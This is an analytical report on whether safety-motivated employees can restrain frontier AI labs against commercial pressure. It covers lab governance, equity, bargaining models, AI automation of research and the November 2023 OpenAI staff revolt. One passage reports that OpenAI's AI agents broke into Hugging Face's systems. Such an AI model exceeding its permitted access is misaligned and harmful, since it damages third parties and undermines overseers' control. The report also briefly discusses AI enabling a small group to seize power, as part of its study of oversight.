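# Safety-motivated employees as a check on commercial pressure inside AI labs

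## The claim, and who decides what inside an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some employees fear what such models could do and took the job because of that fear. People in and around the labs often argue that these employees act as a check on their leaders. When releasing a model would bring in revenue but might be dangerous, they say, these employees will refuse to go along, and the company will have to give way because it cannot work without them.

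By most accounts, the fear is sincere. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that Anthropic's employees, up to the chief executive, honestly believe their product could destroy humanity. He wrote this while the company was preparing what many expected to be the largest stock-market listing in history. The sincerity of the fear does not establish whether it restrains anybody.

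### Who makes the claim

Belfield (2020) made an early scholarly version of the claim in *Activism by the AI Community*, a survey of six years of campaigns in which AI researchers and engineers tried to influence their employers, colleagues and governments. He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power that comes from high demand for a small supply of talent. He called the prospects for further organising uncertain. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) builds on his explanation and cites the example of 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, an AI project of the US Department of Defense. That precedent is a limited guide to whether employees could get a lab to hold back its newest model, because Google could drop one contract and remain the same business, whereas the model is what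 the lab sells.

The boldest statement of the claim is *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade. He called the staff of AI labs society's "first line of defense and its last". He argued from supply and demand. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company, but an AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He acknowledged that the number had since grown, but said standout researchers were still paid $5 million a year or more. He also thought that staff have less ego at stake than their leaders and less reason to maximise the share price at all costs.

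He reported that lab executives agree with him in private, a claim no outsider can verify. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, posted publicly that "OpenAI is nothing without its people" (quoted in Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). She acknowledged there that the company depends on its staff, but didn't say what the staff want.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, makes a more modest case. In 2023 it described work at a leading lab as a possible way to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and warned that some roles risk substantial harm. Its later guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, argues that people in certain jobs, such as protecting a model from theft, can reduce risk even if their employer makes the world more dangerous overall. A researcher could do such work for years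 without changing what the chief executive decides, so the advice can be sound even if the argument that safety-motivated employees check commercial pressure fails.

Sceptics reject the idea that employees can act as a check. *Selling out to AI companies is bad* grants that trying to shape the industry's culture made some sense when the labs were small, but calls it deluded to think that one concerned recruit could steer a company of 1,000 people with duties to its investors. Anthropic has since outgrown that figure, with about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The objection is strong against a lone recruit, but it leaves open what several hundred such people could do together.

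### What would count as a check

In this report, a safety-motivated employee is someone whose main reasons for taking or keeping the job include reducing the dangers of AI, whatever team they work on. This can include an engineer who maintains computing clusters, but not a safety team member who is there for the salary.

Commercial pressure is pressure from investors, rivals and the need for revenue to train and release models sooner. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News expected Anthropic's listing to bring new pressure from shareholders to deliver profits. Contracts add to the pressure. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and reported that the company cannot cancel most of them. Anthropic therefore has to make those payments even if a model is not ready.

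A check is a force that makes leadership decide differently than it otherwise would. A delay that staff wanted is therefore no evidence of a check if the chief executive wanted it too. A strong check lets staff block a decision, while a weak one only adds to the drawbacks of going ahead.

Staff dissent is a weak check, and equally determined staff will restrain a lab less as the money at stake grows. Suppose leadership expects to gain G from releasing a model now and to bear a cost C in lawsuits, accidents and bad publicity. It releases the model if G is greater than C. Angry staff add a further cost, D, through resignations, lost time and embarrassment, but this changes the outcome only if G is between C and C + D. Dissent that would cost the company a billion dollars could therefore stop a release worth half a billion more than its other costs, but not one worth ten billion more.

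Some insiders would have even less influence. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, starts from an essay about a hypothetical reckless company with ten employees who take the danger seriously. They have little political capital, and their one advantage is that leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. The essay suggests, hopefully, that they could still put in place safety measures that need few resources, and that they might get 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter with experience of Google guessed closer to 0.3%, and said that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. Even if the essay's more hopeful estimate is right, the ten employees would make the models somewhat safer without changing their leaders' schedule for training and releasing them.

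### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for this subject in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Leaving harms the organisation but does not show managers what was wrong. People who object explain the problem, but this takes effort, and managers can ignore them.

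Exit and voice can help each other, since managers listen more to someone who could plausibly leave. But Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained loudest. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways kept serving their customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most had moved their goods to the road, and losing their business did not push the railway to reform because it could count on public money. Loyalty, in his account, can keep such people in an organization long enough to push for change.

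AI researchers can quit far more easily than most employees. A researcher with several job offers can credibly threaten to quit, but can also simply go, and each departure leaves fewer people to object the next time. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant who had talked to many people who left said that most had gone because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere, and that most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. By this account, the labs were losing their critics and hearing little from them. Another participant guessed that only one or two had quit to protest against safety policies, and a third replied that about six had denounced OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. These numbers were rough impressions, and the participants also disagreed about which departures counted as protests.

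### Who can overrule the chief executive

Day to day, the chief executive and a few deputies decide what to train and when to release it, within whatever safety framework the company has adopted. A safety framework is the lab's published rules on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The three labs differ in who has authority over these executives.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, a public benefit corporation that must by law weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that an earlier board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back after the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit. The present structure rests on an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys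 general of California and Delaware. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify that agreement, should the structure get in the way of a stock-market listing.

Anthropic has published far more detail because it had to file a disclosure document before selling shares to the public. That document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two groups with power over the board of directors. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

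Neither power gives direct control over releases. The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; it would have to change the board and leave the decision to the new directors. The trust also does not set strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Amodei has one vote among the seven founders, so he does not control the 50.1% alone. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

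Most of the trustees are not AI researchers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four serving trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. thezvi judged the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees would rely on somebody inside the company to tell them that a model was dangerous, which could give well-informed employees influence that is not set out in the voting rules.

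Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement. It is part of Google, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's board can overrule them both. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares.

Staff at these companies have no formal vote on releases. Anthropic comes closest to giving employees a formal role in governance. Its Class E stock, for staff other than the co-founders, carries votes on "certain limited matters" and no claim on profits. thezvi read the filing to mean that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would give staff some say in who guards the company's mission, provided the founders agreed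 with them, but no say over a particular model.

### Shares, vesting and tender offers

Lab employees receive much of their pay as shares in the company, or as a promise of shares. The company delivers promised shares in instalments, a process called vesting, commonly over four years. An engineer promised 4,000 shares over four years who resigns after eighteen months might keep 1,500 and forfeit 2,500. If the company's value has risen tenfold in the meantime, the forfeited shares are worth ten times what they were when promised.

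Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff usually have few chances to turn their shares into money. The main one is a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price during a set period. The company decides whether to hold one and who may take part. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its staff can sell on the open market once any restrictions on selling lapse. Google DeepMind's employees receive shares in Alphabet, which has been publicly traded for years.

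Unvested shares make it expensive for employees to leave, and shares of any kind make it expensive for them to say something that lowers the company's value. OpenAI foresaw this conflict when it first took investors' money in 2019. Hetzner reported that investors, like employees, had to agree that the company's charter "always comes first", even if the investors lost some or all of their stake. Such an agreement is easy to sign, and the sums that employees might have to give up have grown enormously since then.

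### The argument in six premises

The argument that safety-motivated employees restrain their labs depends on six claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, so the report tests each one below against what employees did and how their companies responded.

1. **The lab depends on these people.** It isn't enough that AI talent is scarce; the scarce people must include the safety-motivated ones. The dependence may also be temporary. A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised* argued that if AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves, researchers have "a shrinking window before they lose their power".

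2. **Enough of them rank safety above pay and loyalty.** Believing that AI is dangerous does not settle this, since a person can hold the belief and also want the shares, trust the chief executive or like their colleagues.

3. **They know what leadership is doing.** Nobody can object to a decision they have not heard about. In the LessWrong discussion one participant described poor flows of information as the normal state of any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, without anyone intending to hide things.

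4. **They can act together.** Even the venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary accepted that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets. His remedy was organisation: elected board representatives, or councils of workers with a right to advise executives.

5. **Leadership cannot cheaply silence or replace them.** The same commentary concedes that when people resign because they cannot change the company's direction, others take their places, "often with similar ideas". Similar ideas would keep the concern alive inside the lab, but a company that can refill the post has lost little by ignoring the person who left it.

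6. **Their action lowers risk instead of moving it elsewhere.** Staff who slow one lab may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and staff who walk out may start a rival of their own, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. It is tempting for employees to assume that their own company is the one that ought to be ahead. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes the difficulty: people at every lab can believe this, and they cannot all be right.

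## How much a lab loses when researchers leave

A threat to resign can influence a chief executive only if the resignation would hurt the company. The labs' pay suggests that losing many employees at once would hurt them. OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune repeated. That comes to about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put stock pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies. Calcalist reported that some research and engineering staff also got one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

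Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that bidding in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that pays this much presumably expects to lose at least as much if the researcher leaves.

How scarce these people are depends on who is counted. Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe*, summarising a Euronews analysis, estimated that a few hundred people worldwide can build the most advanced systems. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the data company Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Both numbers can be right, because most of the 20,900 work on models that only a few of them could design and train from start to finish. Forty people would be a tenth of a group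 of 400 but are only 0.2% of the larger group.

### Labs lose people all the time

AI labs already cope with a lot of staff turnover. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many recruits were still with their employer after two years. Zeki also used public information, to compare hires with departures in research and engineering.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Research and engineering hires per leaver (Zeki, in Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki, in Nolan) |
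|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | about 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

The columns cover different groups and years, and Meta's retention figure is for the whole company, not only its AI staff. Even so, OpenAI lost about a third of its recruits within two years while its research staff nearly doubled each year, so a lab can survive steady departures.

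Forty people leaving on the same day would be harder for a lab to absorb than forty leaving over time. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, a technology executive said that jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or longer. New recruits also need time to learn how the lab works. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) pointed out that research depends on trust and on teams that have worked together for years, so departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

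Google DeepMind has lost eminent researchers without changing direction. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to found a start-up. The same afternoon Demis Hassabis said he would become DeepMind's chairman and hand day-to-day control to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Thirteen of the 29 named authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left.

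Five current and former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures, including cash offers, shares in rivals that were about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science to commercial work on Gemini. Google continued that shift and moved some AlphaFold authors to Gemini projects. These researchers left alone or in small groups and for mixed reasons, so their exits are weak evidence about what a coordinated threat to leave would achieve.

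### When leaders give way

Leaders facing such a threat can compare the cost of refusing with the cost of conceding. Suppose n people say they will leave unless the company meets a demand. If p is the chance that they carry out the threat and L(n) is what the company loses when they go, refusing has an expected cost of p × L(n). Conceding has a cost C. Leaders concede when

p × L(n) > C

When the demand is to hold back a model, C is the profit the company gives up minus the release costs it avoids, which made up all of C in the earlier example. The condition assumes that the group leaves together or not at all, and that leaders care only about the expected cost.

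In this invented example, one departure costs a lab $20 million in recruitment and lost work. Forty departures on the same day cost $2 billion, a hundred times as much, because colleagues can cover for one missing person but not for forty. Staff might threaten to leave unless the lab pays outsiders $5 million to test its next model, or unless it delays training by six weeks at a cost of $600 million. Leaders think a single researcher has a 50% chance of carrying out the threat and a group of forty has a 40% chance, because some members might back out.

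| Who threatens to leave | p | L(n) | p × L(n) | Outside testing (C = $5 million) | Six-week delay (C = $600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million | Leaders concede | Leaders refuse |
| Forty researchers | 0.4 | $2 billion | $800 million | Leaders concede | Leaders concede |

The lone researcher could not win the delay even if leaders were certain he would leave, because losing him would cost only $20 million, while the delay would cost $600 million. Losing the forty would cost $2 billion, so they win the delay as long as leaders put the chance of a walkout above 30% ($600 million divided by $2 billion). If losing forty people cost only forty times as much as losing one, the total would be $800 million and the threshold would rise to 75%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the forty work on the same things, because forty people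 scattered across a large company do less damage by leaving than the forty who run its main training project.

Employees and leaders can both change these quantities. A threat to leave is more believable when employees have another job available, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after Microsoft offered to hire them, and less believable when they would forfeit shares by leaving. Leaders can make private offers to members of the group or hire replacements early. When deciding whether to meet a demand, they may also consider that doing so could lead to another.

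A similar worry about precedent shaped how Anthropic dealt with threats to leave for more money. OODA Loop reported that when Meta was making very large offers to researchers in 2025, Dario Amodei said he would not match them because that would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. He chose to risk losing individual researchers rather than renegotiate everyone's pay.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. This was a much smaller concession than delaying training would be. Curi also reported that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so the researchers may not have been the deciding influence.

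A lab can also lose less from a delay than one might expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, then its newest and most capable model, on 7 August 2026. Over the following week, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Astra's delay was still a setback for OpenAI, but few of the chips sat idle. This lowers C, which may encourage employees who want one model held back, but it is less welcome to those who want the lab's research as a whole to slow down.

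### If only the safety researchers leave

The loss depends heavily on what work the departing employees did. Training may stop if the engineers who train a model quit, but it can continue without the researchers who study whether the model deceives its users.

The executive who spoke to TechTarget about hiring times counted safety researchers among the most aggressively recruited people in AI, together with the engineers who build large models. This is one executive's impression, and how hard safety researchers are to hire doesn't show how much a lab loses when they leave, since a lab could take a year to replace one and still release its next model on time.

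Anthropic's use of computing power gives a rough idea of how much research could continue without its safety researchers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic warned that this is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time but less computing power than training a model. The share of its researchers who work on safety could therefore be well above 6%. But if they all left, the work that uses most of the computing power could still continue.

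Losing safety researchers would hurt the company in less direct ways. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. If so, an exodus from the safety teams could drive away some of the people who build the models. Safety concerns can spread beyond the person who leaves. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns.

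Hiring data only modestly support the investor's view. Anthropic, the lab most closely associated with safety, took 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, but Meta, which was offering a lot of cash, took 21%. SignalFire had earlier found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. It attributed Anthropic's appeal to the freedom it gives employees, its flexible working arrangements and the popularity of its model, Claude, among programmers, all of which would remain if a safety team resigned.

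Regulators would probably notice the departures too. A lab that asks officials to trust its tests is in a weaker position if the people who designed them have just left and explained why. How much this hurts the lab depends on whether officials can delay a release or only criticize it.

A lab's own rules can also make safety researchers harder to do without. After its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence, throughout training, that its models behave as intended. While that requirement stands, losing the people who produce this evidence could delay a model almost as surely as losing the engineers who train it. But OpenAI's leaders set the requirement, and they could relax it if the company had too few staff to meet it.

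The threat to leave would therefore be strongest coming from people who build the models and also fear them, because their departure would slow the work that brings in revenue.

### When AI does the research

Researchers have all of this leverage because the lab needs their work, and AI systems are taking over part of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published estimates of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where Claude does large pieces of a task under close human direction.

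This does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to produce the ratings. A month earlier, it had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

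OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each day that a person in its research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

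According to OpenAI's account, several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents for help, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Experienced employees are hard to replace partly because they know why the company's systems break and how to fix them. The company loses less when such an employee leaves if an agent can answer the same questions.

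Automation reduces L(n) in the bargaining condition. If agents could take over enough of the forty researchers' work to cut the loss from $2 billion to $500 million, leaders would refuse the six-week delay even if they were sure all forty would leave. The lab may also lose more from the delay, because it gives up more progress in six weeks when its research runs faster.

People who write about how AI could help small groups seize power make a broader version of this argument. Rulers have always needed other people to fight and to run the government, and these people could refuse. A ruler whose AI systems did this work would need fewer of them. Tom Davidson, who studies this danger, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a tiny group, "possibly just one person", could gain extreme control over how AI is built and used (reposted in *News You Can Use*, 2025). This could happen first in an AI lab,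 since its researchers are building the systems that may replace them. Axios reported that some of these researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink.

However, the researchers who remain may become more important. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. This has already happened at Anthropic, where the people who review code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

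Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole process would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With 26% of the work automated, it would go 1.35 times as fast. With 90% automated, it would go ten times as fast, and the people doing the remaining tenth would limit the pace of the whole process. If they walked out, nearly all progress would stop. There would also be fewer of them, which might make it easier for them to agree on what to demand.

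This reply works only while the remaining tasks need people. A lab can review less code, or have another AI system review it. Anthropic's automated monitoring already flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work for further review each week, and about 50 of those reach a human. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to do safety research too. Computing power also limits progress, and executives decide who gets it.

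Leaders also have some say in who remains. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Executives make many of those decisions themselves and can give the rest to staff they trust. If the lab needed the approval of ten safety-motivated engineers, each would have far more power than any of today's forty, so a chief executive who didn't want to be constrained would have a strong reason to choose ten other people.

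## November 2023: the staff letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023 nearly every OpenAI employee threatened to quit, and within days the directors reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive they had just dismissed. It is the clearest case of staff overturning a decision made at the top of a frontier lab. But it is an awkward precedent for safety, because the employees were defending the chief executive against directors whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

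Much of the first-hand evidence came out at the spring 2026 trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, had accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The witnesses testified under oath, but about events two and a half years earlier, and some had large sums or their reputations at stake. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he planned to appeal. His claims concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict did not settle why the board dismissed Altman or why the staff wanted him back.

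### From the dismissal to the return

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before he acted, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever said in a deposition that most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

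On 16 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever and three other directors signed the papers that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University.

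The directors announced the decision the next day, a Friday, and gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not say what he had concealed. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he left the company. Three senior researchers quit the same day in solidarity, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

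By Saturday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could employ the people who left, according to documents that emerged in court and were reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors were discussing a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run both companies. Sutskever disliked the idea and recalled in his deposition that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

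On Sunday Murati told a director she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. A few hours before the stock market opened on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

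The employees' letter to the board became public that Monday. In it, they demanded that every director resign and that the company reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as new independent directors. They wrote that if the board refused, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too, four days after putting his name to the dismissal, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in it.

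Maginative updated its count during the day, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the end-of-day total.

| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of about 770 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First report | more than 500 | 65% |
| 11:45 am | more than 650 | 84% |
| 2:11 pm | more than 700 | 91% |
| 6:58 pm | 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still refused to resign on Monday. But Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him stepped down, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* noted. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Taylor became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took another seat. Hurd did not join.

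The staff had got their chief executive back and most of the old board out, but they had less influence over who joined the new board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others, although Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors.

### Why the directors took the threat seriously

Microsoft's offer gave all 770 employees a job to go to, and Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". Brockman and the three researchers had already left. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Nadella said in court that he had feared a mass exit and made his offer partly to keep the group together and away from Google and Musk.

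In the bargaining condition set out earlier, n was almost the whole company, so the loss L(n) was almost everything OpenAI had, and even a small chance p of a walkout would have made the expected loss from refusing large. But the condition applies only if the people deciding care about that loss, and these directors may not have cared about it in the usual way.

Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. This was Murati's interpretation of their motives during the conflict, but Sutskever's deposition gives it some support. He recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed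 without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, as he remembered it, replied in effect that it would be consistent with the mission.

A director who thinks that way will not give in merely to save the company. But Microsoft's offer changed the likely result of a walkout. Without it, OpenAI's researchers might have scattered across the industry, slowing the work for a while. The offer meant they could instead carry on together under Altman at a company whose directors answered to shareholders. Toner said it "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. On this account, the directors gave way partly because standing firm would have moved the danger to a company they could not supervise.

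### How much of it was a bluff

Many of the people who signed did not want to work for Microsoft. One former employee told Business Insider soon after the crisis that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech described relief among staff who no longer had to move to Microsoft. Employees thought the company was slow and bureaucratic. It had verbally promised to match their pay, but they doubted that it would replace their shares, according to a summary on Best of AI. All three sites were repeating the Business Insider article, which relied on a handful of anonymous current and former employees, so it is hard to say how many of the 747 were bluffing.

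The letter's wording allowed the employees who signed it to bluff. In a passage quoted by Gulf News, they wrote that Microsoft had jobs for them "should we choose to join", but none of them promised to go.

Still, an engineer who disliked Microsoft might have disliked staying at OpenAI without Altman even more. Each employee could rank three outcomes: Altman returning, moving to Microsoft, or staying at OpenAI without him. The signers presumably put his return first. For those who put Microsoft last, the threat was a bluff. The ranking also depended on what colleagues did, since an engineer might happily stay at OpenAI if 700 employees remained but leave if only 70 did. If Altman's closest allies had left, some of those who were bluffing might have followed, but the directors conceded before the threat was tested.

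### Four reasons to sign

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Reuters reported that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend. There are competing explanations for the staff's revolt, and the most obvious is loyalty to Altman.

Signing the letter is poor evidence that a person trusted Altman, because two of his best-informed critics signed it. Murati had listed her complaints about his management in a document in 2022, and she later testified that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever had spent a year wanting Altman gone. Some other events are consistent with loyalty to Altman, since the three researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job, and hundreds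 of employees joined an online campaign for his return.

The second explanation is money. Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that no money had yet arrived, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Some investors were considering marking their OpenAI holdings down to zero, apparently to pressure the board. Employees who had expected to sell within weeks might be left with shares that nobody would buy.

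If employees signed mainly to protect the share sale, those with the most to sell should have signed soonest, and people should have talked about the sale. The first prediction can't be tested because no published list matches signatures to shareholdings. Some testimony supports the second. A former employee who signed the letter told a journalist in 2025 that colleagues had repeatedly discussed, on Slack and elsewhere, how the crisis would affect the sale. One person quoted by Business Insider said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake.

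OpenAI's lawyers argued the opposite, writing to California's attorney general in May 2025 that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted solely for their financial stakes. That may be true, but money can be a major motive without being the only one. The share sale alone is also unlikely to explain why 97% of the company signed, because the signers almost certainly included recent recruits with few shares to sell. Even so, the value of their future shares was also at risk.

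A third possibility is that employees thought the directors were wrecking OpenAI and its mission. If so, even people who distrusted Altman would have signed because they considered the alternative worse, and they would have been angry mainly about how the directors had behaved. The signers wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", but this is weak evidence, since people protecting their shares would have written the same thing.

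The later testimony is better evidence. According to Calcalist, Sutskever explained his change of side by saying, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". Murati gave a similar reason, that she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to a summary of her testimony on Particle News. Both had an interest in giving a principled account of why they turned against a board they had helped. But their explanation fits the fact that they signed while still thinking badly of Altman, which loyalty cannot explain. The former employee who described the talk about the share sale also said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman and believed they could either sign or watch the company die.

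Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed out of concern for safety. She told the jury she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to safety. A similar argument seems to have swayed Toner, one of the directors Campbell was asking to resign. Campbell is only one witness and can't speak for all the safety staff, but her account shows that a safety-motivated employee could sign without valuing Altman or her shares above safety.

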